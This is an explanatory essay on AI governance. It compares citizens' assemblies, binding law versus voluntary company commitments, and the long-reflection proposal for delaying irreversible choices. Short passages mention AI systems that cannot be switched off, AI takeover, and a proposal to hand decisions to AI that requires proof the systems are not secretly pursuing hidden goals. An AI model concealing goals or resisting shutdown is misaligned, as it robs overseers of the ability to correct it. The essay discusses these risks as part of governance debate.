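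The online forums that Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project favour can reach far more people than either method. Landemore told Chwalisz that she hesitates to describe mass online participation as deliberation when people post and vote at different times, because not everyone hears the same arguments and gets a chance to respond. She considers it useful, but closer to adding up opinions.

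### Which tasks suit an assembly

Deciding about AI involves several tasks, and an assembly is better at some than others. The blog post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four: stating values, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing whether institutions acted properly.

Suppose the loan model suddenly starts refusing almost everyone in one city. Engineers with access to the bank's systems need to find out why quickly. An assembly that meets over several weekends would be too slow, even if its members had the skills. Publishing the details could also help someone exploit the fault. Xiyue therefore leaves diagnosis to specialists.

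A public assembly is well suited to stating values because it can do so before anything goes wrong, when slowness does no harm. For example, it could discuss how many wrongly refused applications a society should tolerate in exchange for cheaper loans. Members would need to understand the trade-off, but not how to repair the model. Xiyue cites the French climate assembly, which started with a target for cutting emissions and worked out policies to meet it while discussing who should bear the burden.

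An emergency response needs both speed and public authority. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set limits in advance, within which officials can act quickly. For example, it might allow a regulator to suspend a lending model without a hearing for up to two weeks. This works only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen. The more worrying AI emergencies may be those nobody has foreseen, and officials would then have to interpret limits that an assembly wrote for something else.

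Afterwards an assembly could review whether the bank and the regulator kept to those limits. Xiyue thinks this suits an assembly well, because members would be judging conduct against norms that the public shares. But they cannot judge whether the regulator acted too late until a technical investigation has established when the regulator could have known about the fault, so they need a report from investigators who work for neither the bank nor the regulator.

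### Can organisers steer the result?

Organisers choose the question, the timetable and the experts, so they could guide an assembly to the answer they want without telling anyone how to vote. Landemore told Chwalisz about a former member of the French assembly on assisted dying who complained that members had very little control over these choices. The members could have written the final report themselves, but they left it to the facilitators because they had never learned to work together and did not trust one another.

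Defenders can point to studies, cited by Kyi and colleagues, which found that assembly members can see through attempts by powerful groups to frame an issue. This is more reassuring about biased speakers than about the agenda, because members can notice a slanted presentation more easily than an option that nobody has mentioned.

Landemore would rather give control to an assembly's members. She helped organise an assembly on property taxes in Connecticut with a governance committee of 17 people who were to give up their votes on a fixed date. The assembly's members would then choose the experts and decide how to use their time, within some basic rules, although someone else had picked the topic.

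Another safeguard is a separate body to watch the organisers. An assembly of about 65 Brussels residents on digital technology in autumn 2026 has a panel of experts that monitors the quality of the content and the process (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). The experts also advise the members and help analyse their proposals, so they are partly checking their own work.

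### Do confident speakers dominate?

Quotas can ensure that an assembly includes both a retired cleaner and a barrister, but not that both of them speak. If the barrister does most of the talking, the assembly will look representative even though its conclusions are largely his. This would weaken the legitimacy argument, and the knowledge argument even more, because an error that only the cleaner has noticed will stay hidden if she never mentions it.

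The usual remedies for unequal influence are small groups, facilitators and seating plans. These are sensible, but using them does not prove that everyone had equal influence. For better evidence, organisers could record who spoke, whose proposals reached the final text, and whether quieter members changed their votes more often than talkative ones. The questionnaires in a deliberative poll also help, because they let participants disagree with the loudest person at the table without having to win an argument.

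Warmth between members may both help and hinder deliberation. Landemore told Chwalisz that members of the French climate assembly were cautious at first but hugging and joking by the third session, and she now thinks such bonds make collective intelligence possible. People who trust one another are more willing to admit ignorance or change their minds, but they may also be reluctant to spoil the mood by objecting.

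### Is AI too technical for ordinary people?

People can deliberate about AI without being able to read a model's code, which most cannot do and would not learn in a few weekends. In a talk that appears in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Chwalisz argues that experts can say what is possible, but the public has to say what is desirable. For example, an engineer can tell an assembly that a lower cut-off score for loans would mean fewer wrongful refusals and more unpaid loans, and the members can choose between the two without knowing any engineering.

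This division of labour works as long as the experts are right about what is possible. If the bank's engineer tells members that a model's refusals can't be explained, they may stop demanding explanations, even if another engineer would have called them expensive but feasible. The choice of experts therefore becomes more important. Members should hear from specialists who disagree about the facts as well as from people who disagree about values, and should be able to call new specialists when an answer seems too convenient.

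### Is participation just decoration?

Organisations can use public participation for ethics washing, just as they can use published principles. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Mona Sloane and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing", and *Power to the People?* (Abeba Birhane and colleagues, 2022) also warns that organisations can co-opt participation.

Many supporters of assemblies criticize existing efforts to consult the public on AI. Chwalisz names three weaknesses in the experiments that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have run: the companies set the agenda, the results do not bind them, and the procedures fall short of established standards, for example by leaving out people who know nothing about AI. She asks whether a process that a company commissions can ever count as democratic oversight of that company. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance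 the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) argues that there are plenty of experiments with deliberation on AI, but few have a realistic plan for influencing those in power. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) warns that online platforms can generate a lot of engagement but very little influence.

Landemore responds that assemblies should have more power, because she thinks purely advisory ones are weak and easy to capture. She regards the French climate assembly as a partial model. President Macron promised to submit its proposals to a referendum or to parliament, or to enact them directly as regulations, although existing institutions kept the final say. The members chose not to ask for a referendum because they thought the public would reject their proposals.

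Most assemblies probably don't need binding power to influence decisions. Before the first meeting, an authority can promise to answer every recommendation, with reasons, by a set date, and outsiders can then check whether it did. But someone has to keep checking after the assembly ends. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on sortition and deliberation, and should pay more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Patel and Wilson similarly want a global assembly to build links with social movements. In the lending example, a consumer group or a trade union could still be asking the government about the assembly's recommendations two years later. If the bank had commissioned the assembly instead, these groups could embarrass the bank, but only a law could make it comply.

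## The case that trust requires binding rules, and the record of voluntary promises

A company can ignore a published principle or an assembly's recommendation with few consequences, so supporters of binding law think both are a poor basis for trust. Suppose a bank promises to test its loan model for bias every year and then skips a year. The bank saves the price of a test, and applicants risk being refused unfairly. An applicant has good reason to believe the promise only if someone with power over the bank is likely to notice the missing test and punish the bank for it.

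By this argument, trust requires binding rules even if many bankers and engineers mean what they promise, because an applicant cannot see their intentions and the people who replace them may have different ones.

### Why principles worked in medicine

Principles for AI closely resemble those of medical ethics, which encourages people who want to start from principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that medicine's principles work because doctors also have a common aim, a long professional history, proven methods for applying principles, and legal accountability. He thinks AI development lacks all four.

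Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first. A company that builds a loan model owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders, and the loan applicant isn't its customer. Mittelstadt admits that hospitals and drug companies have to watch their finances too, but replies that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. That reply makes the first contrast depend on the fourth, since the law protects the common aim. The first contrast also matters less when a hospital uses AI, because its doctors still owe their patients the same duties.

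Doctors have spent centuries working out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many disciplines, and the codes of the main computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and give little specific advice. This difference should shrink as the field gets older, but Mittelstadt also describes a permanent obstacle. A surgeon often learns quickly that an operation has gone wrong, whereas the developers of a loan model may never hear about the people it wrongly refused.

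Medicine also has tested ways of turning principles into decisions, including ethics committees, accreditation and earlier cases. In 2019 AI developers had nothing comparable. Mittelstadt argues that agreeing on fairness did not help them much, because the word has several defensible meanings that lead to different requirements, and agreeing on the word does not justify choosing any one of them. Developers now have more tests and auditing tools, but these still leave important questions open. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, admitted that it could not always tell whether a model had crossed the danger thresholds in its own safety policy.

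Finally, a negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the right to practise. The ACM and the IEEE can only expel a member, and in most countries that person can keep building software without a licence. Mittelstadt thought stronger accountability was unlikely in the near term. He was too pessimistic, since the EU and several American states have now passed laws for AI developers, but these laws bind companies rather than individual engineers. He also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police facial recognition.

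Legal accountability is probably the most important of the four. It holds doctors to their common aim, and it gives medical boards and ethics committees much of their authority.

### What codes of ethics change at work

If sanctions matter this much, codes of ethics without them should have little effect on behaviour, and the studies Mittelstadt cites point that way. In one, the ACM's code made little difference to the day-to-day decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of earlier studies found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. But an employer can enforce a code without any law, so this is evidence for sanctions in general.

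Smith, Luka, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States who worked with generative AI, and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs in several countries. Product managers coordinate the teams that build software, and engineers and company ethicists often regard them as the people who decide whether an ethical concern will stop a product. The managers themselves described upholding standards that their superiors had set. They could review their team's work or protect private data on their own initiative, but they needed support from above to conduct an audit or delay a launch.

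Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely in organisations that had both principles and committed leaders. Principles seem to matter inside a company when its leaders back them. But the survey relied on people's reports of their own workplaces, and companies that take ethics seriously may be more likely both to adopt principles and to run audits.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, question the usual assumption in research of this kind that a principle exists first and people then follow it or fail to. They interviewed 14 people who design or oversee AI systems used against human trafficking, including police officers, researchers, and staff of companies and civil society groups. The interviewees shared a commitment to fighting exploitation, so a conflict between ethics and profit cannot fully explain their different choices.

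Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people's professions and institutions affect which problems they recognise as ethical. An investigator may want a system that detects as many trafficking cases as possible, while someone who supports survivors may worry more about the people it wrongly flags. Developers use some features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but those features also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A developer who treats the choice of features as a technical matter may never ask whom it could harm. In lending, a data scientist has to decide what counts as failing to repay. If she includes payments that are one week late, the model will penalise people with irregular wages before anyone has consulted the bank's fairness principle.

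Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot show how common this is, but the study identifies a limit to sanctions. A fine can push a bank to follow a rule it understands, but cannot by itself make the bank's staff notice a harm they have never thought of as an ethical question. Do-Ngoc and Carmel want institutions that bring the knowledge of affected communities into design, and a law could require this.

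### An authority that people can see at work

Knowles and Richards draw on sociological work about large institutions to explain how binding rules might produce trust even among people who know nothing about AI. Patients can trust a hospital without investigating each doctor because they believe the medical system has ways of dealing with bad ones. For AI to earn trust in the same way, Knowles and Richards think it needs a shared language for describing systems, recognised norms, and officials with the power to enforce them. If people see companies break the norms without punishment, the norms lose their authority.

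In lending, the software company would document the model's training data and test results. Auditors would compare this record with agreed measures of fairness and with earlier decisions about similar models. These decisions would build up like case law. A regulator could then take a bad model out of use and tell the public. Loan applicants would not need to read any of the documents.

Knowles and Richards suggest that explaining to the public how a model works could reduce trust, because it implies that people have to check AI for themselves. They still want people to be able to challenge AI, including in court. But an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know the reasons for it, which are different from a general account of how the model works.

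The model explains trust better than it ensures that the trust is warranted. A regulator could impress the public with a few well-publicised fines while missing most violations, and people who never look at the evidence would find it hard to notice. Someone outside the regulator, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, has to check its work.

### Ethics washing and honest failure

Supporters of binding law have particular reason to worry about ethics washing, because companies may use it to avoid regulation as well as to improve their reputations. Mittelstadt points out that companies that publicly commit to ethical principles give policymakers a reason not to legislate.

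A broken promise alone does not prove ethics washing. Suppose two banks promise to run a bias test every year, and both miss it. The first had hired someone to run the test, told the regulator when she left, and completed it three months late. The second never budgeted for the test, but cited its promise when it asked legislators to drop a bill. Only the second is guilty of ethics washing, though outsiders see only that both banks missed the test.

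To tell the banks apart, an investigator would need to know what each one spent, whether it ever made a real sacrifice, such as delaying a product, what it did after discovering the failure, and what its lobbyists were asking for at the time. Smith and colleagues note that ethics washing tends to involve activities that need few resources and hardly affect daily operations, but a company can adopt the same measures sincerely, so an investigator can learn little from them.

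A company's vocabulary is also weak evidence of its conduct, since it could test a model for bias and call that safety work, or publish an essay on ethics without testing anything. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used the word "ethics" or a related form, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. They connect this to a wider preference among companies for words like "safety" over the language of justice.

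### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The White House did not set up a system to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

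Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

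The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
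| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives a score of 17% for the security of model weights. This differs from the score in the table because Palantir counts as zero in the abstract's figure but has full marks in the table. This commitment had the lowest score on either figure.

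A company can score zero without having broken its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its weights, because doing so could help a thief. Some companies barely develop models and have few weights to guard. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or image models for the promise to cover. Meta scored a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

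The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. But secret compliance does little to help people decide whom to trust, because outsiders can't distinguish it from doing nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role, and come with reports that the public can check.

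### What newer scores show

For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are expert judgements on different questions, so they cannot show whether companies have improved since Wang and colleagues scored them.

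Five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and had reversed earlier bans on military use. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. The institute could not assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this information.

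Companies also seem to have become less open. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores what AI companies disclose, the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, not far above the 37 of 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more organisations have adopted policies on responsible AI, but this work has not kept pace with their deployment of AI.

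Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so the institute is not a neutral judge. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers build in the safety controls they need. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but a company that releases its models openly can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral had none.

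Mistral's last place is awkward for supporters of binding law too, because the company is based in the EU, a leader in regulating AI. Supporters can reply that many of the EU's rules had not taken effect by June 2026, and that the index depends heavily on what companies choose to publish.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to add stricter safeguards before a model crossed a threshold, and to pause development and deployment if it could not do so in time. On 24 February 2026 it published version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause.

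Anthropic explained that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. More powerful models had arrived before longer studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly on safety and become more interested in competitiveness. Some safeguards were beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited a report in which the think tank RAND judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". An executive was blunter about competition, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

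Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals on which it would grade itself publicly. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that their view of the change went from rather negative to more positive. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger an expensive pause. But they object that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and must invite outside review only in narrow circumstances.

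It is unclear how firm the original promise was. Williams and Freund report that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought it would be strange if earlier writing on such promises had meant that a company would delay only if its competitors did too. Either reading weakens the idea that a voluntary promise can justify trust, because Anthropic either withdrew a firm promise when it looked hard to keep or let people rely on one it had not made.

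Anthropic's decision to rewrite its promise looks more like honest failure than ethics washing, though the evidence is mixed. The company had paid for real safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests about weapons, and it openly announced and explained the change. But it made the change before its models reached the levels at which the promise would have been most burdensome to keep.

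One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to build AI that can improve itself, at the risk of permanently losing control of it. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. It also wanted quantitative thresholds, which might make it clearer when a model had crossed one.

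Anthropic's own reasons make a good case for binding law. If no company can pause without losing ground to rivals that continue, a rule that stops all of them at once would remove that obstacle. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it does.

### What voluntary rules do better

The most obvious advantage of voluntary rules is speed. Seven companies made their promises to the White House in July 2023, when the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed more than two years earlier, was still a year from entering into force.

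Companies can also revise their own rules quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Quick revision helps when AI systems can do things that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But because the company that revises the policy also has to follow it, it can remove a safeguard that has become inconvenient.

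Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal without focusing on legal risk, and can apply across countries with different legal systems. Such measures may even outlast government rules. A later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the promises companies had made to his White House. Still, a statute is harder to rescind than an executive order.

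The strongest point in favour of voluntary rules is that they can become law. Legislators who have watched companies follow a rule know it is workable. Anthropic believes that policies like its own informed laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Williams and Freund agree that such frameworks, which 11 other companies have adopted since 2023, laid a foundation for regulation. This supports letting companies experiment and then making the successful rules compulsory more than it supports leaving them voluntary. According to Anthropic, the duty that became law was to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which is a much smaller burden on a company than pausing.

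## The case for long deliberation before irreversible decisions

If a legislature passes a bad law on AI lending models, a later legislature can repeal it, and banks can reconsider the applicants they refused. Some decisions about AI may be impossible to reverse. For example, a government might put AI systems in charge of enforcing a constitution that nobody can amend. Supporters of long deliberation want humanity to postpone such decisions until people have had far more time to work out what they value.

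The idea of deliberating at length before irreversible decisions comes mainly from the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. They want much more deliberation than supporters of shared principles or citizens' assemblies do, but about far fewer decisions. A bank, for example, could keep using its loan model while the deliberation went on.

### Safety first, then reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed a three-phase strategy for humanity. The forum post *What is existential security* lists the phases as reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security means that the risk of extinction, or of another catastrophe that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, is low and stays low. Even a small yearly risk is too high if it continues. At one in a thousand a year, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving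 for 10,000 years.

In Ord's proposal, people would first reach safety and then take their time deciding which future to aim for. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a post on a personal blog, quotes the main passages. Ord wanted "a final answer" to the question of which future is best. If reason couldn't settle some disagreements, people would look for the future that best reconciled the remaining views. He guessed that this process would be worth taking "centuries (or more)" over before making major irreversible changes.

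*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes interviews from 2018 in which MacAskill suggested even longer periods. In one he imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he mentioned a million years. He thought that for a civilisation that might last billions of years, 10,000 years was like the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career.

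Neither philosopher published a detailed plan, and critics have often assumed a stricter one than Ord has in mind. In comments on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord explained that he would be cautious about giving the reflection any formal structure. He wants to continue the messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has improved morality over thousands of years. Only radical steps would have to wait, such as settling the galaxy or building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. People could still develop narrower and safer tools.

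### Why wait?

MacAskill begins with past moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet he defended slavery. Every earlier society seems to have made moral errors that it could not see, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to avoid them. The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* adds that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that people today might take factory farming. This argument does not depend on objective moral truths, because someone who thinks values are only human attitudes can still regret a choice she made before she understood it.

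Most moral errors have been temporary, because rulers die and their successors change course. MacAskill worries that AI could remove this safeguard. His *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues that people could build AI systems to pursue their values indefinitely, since software can copy itself exactly and does not age. This would cause lock-in, a state in which people can no longer practically change values or institutions.

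*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists other ways this could happen, including a global concentration of power, space settlement and the design of new kinds of beings. MacAskill is not very confident that any of them will happen. Still, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* he estimates that the variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely the possible outcomes differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If so, a society could prevent AI accidents and rebellion and still permanently lock in the wrong values.

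Finally, delay seems to do far less harm than a permanent error. Ord has calculated that humanity could wait for up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what it could achieve. To someone who cares as much about people in the distant future as about people today, this is the most persuasive of MacAskill and Ord's reasons, but it is much less persuasive to someone with a disease that a postponed technology might have cured.

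### Viatopia: a good place to decide from

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines viatopia as a halfway stage at which society is already "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. A teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will keep her options open. Similarly, a society might know how to put itself in a good position to choose without knowing what it should choose. The long reflection is one version of viatopia, but there may be others.

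MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found their designs appalling. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this approach will not be enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once and people must decide which to tackle first.

He describes a viatopia using Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. For a whole society, these might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He would add conditions that help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time.

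This list is easier to accept than a utopia, but it does not settle the question MacAskill raises against the protopians, which is whether society should speed up AI to cure disease and create abundance or slow down to become wiser and safer. Abundance and safety are both on his list, and he has not yet ranked them. He calls the list provisional and promises more detail in later essays.

### When waiting pays: an illustrative calculation

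A simple calculation shows what the argument for waiting depends on. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose several governments are considering whether to give AI systems permanent control of their courts. They could decide now, or they could create an international body that forbids anyone to do it for n years while people deliberate. Let a be the value they can expect if they decide now, and b the value they can expect if they deliberate first. Each year of delay costs a fraction d of that value. Each year there is also a risk r that the body enforcing the wait becomes permanent or corrupt, in which case assume that all the value is lost. Waiting pays if

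(1 − d)ⁿ × (1 − r)ⁿ × b > a

Suppose the wait lasts 100 years, the cost of delay is negligible and r is 0.5%. The two factors multiply to about 0.61, so b must exceed a by about 65%. The result changes a great deal with the length of the wait and the reliability of the body:

| Length of wait | Yearly risk (r) | Chance that the body stays sound | How large b must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.5% | 95% | 1.05 times a |
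| 100 years | 0.1% | 90% | 1.11 times a |
| 100 years | 0.5% | 61% | 1.65 times a |
| 1,000 years | 0.5% | 0.7% | 150 times a |

MacAskill and Ord defend the wait mostly by arguing that d is tiny. But even if d is zero, a small r can ruin a long wait. r would have to be about one in 20,000 a year for the body to have a 61% chance of staying sound through MacAskill's 10,000 years, and it is hard to think of a human institution that anyone could trust that much.

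The calculation also suggests a stricter rule than deliberating for as long as it takes. People probably learn less from the nine-hundredth year of debate than from the ninth, and another year is worthwhile only if it raises b by more than about d + r, or half a percent in the example with a yearly risk of 0.5%.

A defender of long waits could object that a permanent world body might be dull or oppressive without destroying everything of value. If so, a long wait is easier to justify than the table suggests. However, the formula leaves out the risk that somebody acts before the wait ends, and including that risk would make a long wait harder to justify.

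### Hanson: the enforcer is the danger

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argued that r would be high. According to his reasoning, quoted in the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, most irreversible change comes from many people making small choices that influence one another, rather than from one dramatic decision. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. To prevent such changes for centuries, an authority would have to interfere in people's lives far more than it would to prevent a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government".

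He also doubts that the reflection would end. People would grow used to an unchanging world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

Ord replied that Hanson was attacking a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology or all new choices. One commenter on the forum post likewise thought a long reflection could allow changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as reversing them was possible in principle. Another answered that reversibility depends on how much one is willing to sacrifice to undo a change, and that with a large enough sacrifice, anything except extinction can be reversed. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes would require too great a sacrifice to undo, and whoever decides has considerable power.

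Ord's narrower version answers much of Hanson's complaint. An authority that only stops people from building superintelligence or settling other star systems does not have to control how they marry, trade or vote. But it would have to be strong enough to stop the most powerful governments from building the technology they may want most. One commenter could imagine a moratorium of a few decades on the most powerful AI if the American and Chinese governments were convinced, perhaps after a catastrophe. That would be far shorter than the wait Ord considers ideal, but the body enforcing it would have less time to go wrong.

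In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson doubts that AI makes lock-in likely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them and still change their values, and old software tends to stop working well. For values to last forever, one power would have to keep its own values stable and impose them everywhere, which he considers improbable. He thinks a central power created to protect reflection is one of the likelier causes of lock-in. MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem in what he calls the "lock-in paradox", the idea that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

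If Hanson is right that lock-in is unlikely without such a power, deciding now is less dangerous and waiting is more dangerous. But his evidence comes from organisations run by people, who retire, quarrel and change their minds. It is weak evidence about an institution run by AI systems that its founders built to stay the same.

### Stocker: reaching safety already takes irreversible choices

Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects to the sequence of the phases. He argues that removing the risk of nuclear war before reflecting would take a radically different political order, perhaps a world government or a single state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create such an order is the sort of question the reflection is supposed to answer. MacAskill also imagined that the people reflecting might have enhanced their own intelligence, and whether to do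 that is another such question.

Stocker thinks the wait would not last in any case. If the first group to explore the galaxy stands to gain a lot, it has a reason to leave early. Everyone else knows this, which lowers the value of waiting and gives them a reason to leave too. He expects that preventing this would require authoritarian institutions, and that humanity would again have to make a momentous choice before reflecting on it. He also asks why 500 generations should make sacrifices for people more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us.

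Ord concedes that removing every danger first and reflecting afterwards is "a simplification". He still thinks the order is roughly right, and that people should deal with the most urgent dangers and build good defences before they begin to reflect. He expects most of the dangers that arise during the reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

Stocker is right that humanity cannot become safe without making any important choices, but some are easier to undo than others. Governments can let an arms treaty with an expiry date lapse, whereas a world state with the only nuclear weapons could refuse to dissolve itself. Someone persuaded by both Ord and Stocker could choose the safety measures that later generations can most easily abandon, even when more permanent ones would work slightly better. Such measures do not solve the problem of groups that leave early.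 Inspections could make cheating harder to hide, but they are of little use if nobody can punish a powerful government that cheats openly.

### Would a protected society think well?

The forum post *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a long pause could make people worse at finding moral truths. In trade, engineering and even war, people suffer for misunderstanding the world. Without those pressures, ideas might spread because they are enjoyable or win approval. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and might use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share.

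The post admits that MacAskill's proposal may not prohibit growth, and in Ord's version people continue to do science and build tools. The objection therefore applies mostly to a very strict form of reflection. A milder version of the objection still has some force. People can learn about lending from the effects of different lending rules, but they cannot learn this way about a choice they may make only once.

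Lukas Gloor, in a different criticism that MichaelA quotes, argues that if wise and careful people end up in control of the future, humanity will already have avoided most of the terrible outcomes. He thinks most expected suffering comes from events passing a point of no return before such people have any influence. He was criticizing the view that preventing extinction is enough because later generations can sort out the ethics. His argument suggests that work on specific dangers, such as AI systems that nobody can switch off, should not wait for the reflection to begin.

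### Should AI do the deliberating?

AI might shorten the reflection by doing much of the thinking. In 2018 MacAskill wanted AI systems to offer moral arguments while people kept the final judgement, or at least handed it over only gradually. He said telling AI systems to figure out what was right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do".

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a June guest post for Forethought's newsletter, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with rapid technological change. He argued that they should also keep examining their values, since an AI that preserved today's moral beliefs would also preserve the mistakes in them.

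Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would follow good moral advice from AI systems. Most people hardly think about the suffering of wild animals, for example, and would probably go on ignoring it even if a superintelligent AI told them it mattered. They might also neglect digital minds, which could one day vastly outnumber humans. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by no particular values would have less than a tenth of the value of one guided by a compromise among reasonable moral theories. On that guess, b could be more than ten times a, and even a 100-year wait with a yearly risk of 0.5% would easily be worthwhile. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that the wait could be much shorter, because AI-assisted reflection might make more progress in a few years than people could in a thousand.

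Under the proposal, people would need strong evidence before the handover that the AI systems were not secretly pursuing other goals. The systems would also have to be good at philosophy, have coherent preferences, be willing to change their values for good reasons, and have a record of making good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. People could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

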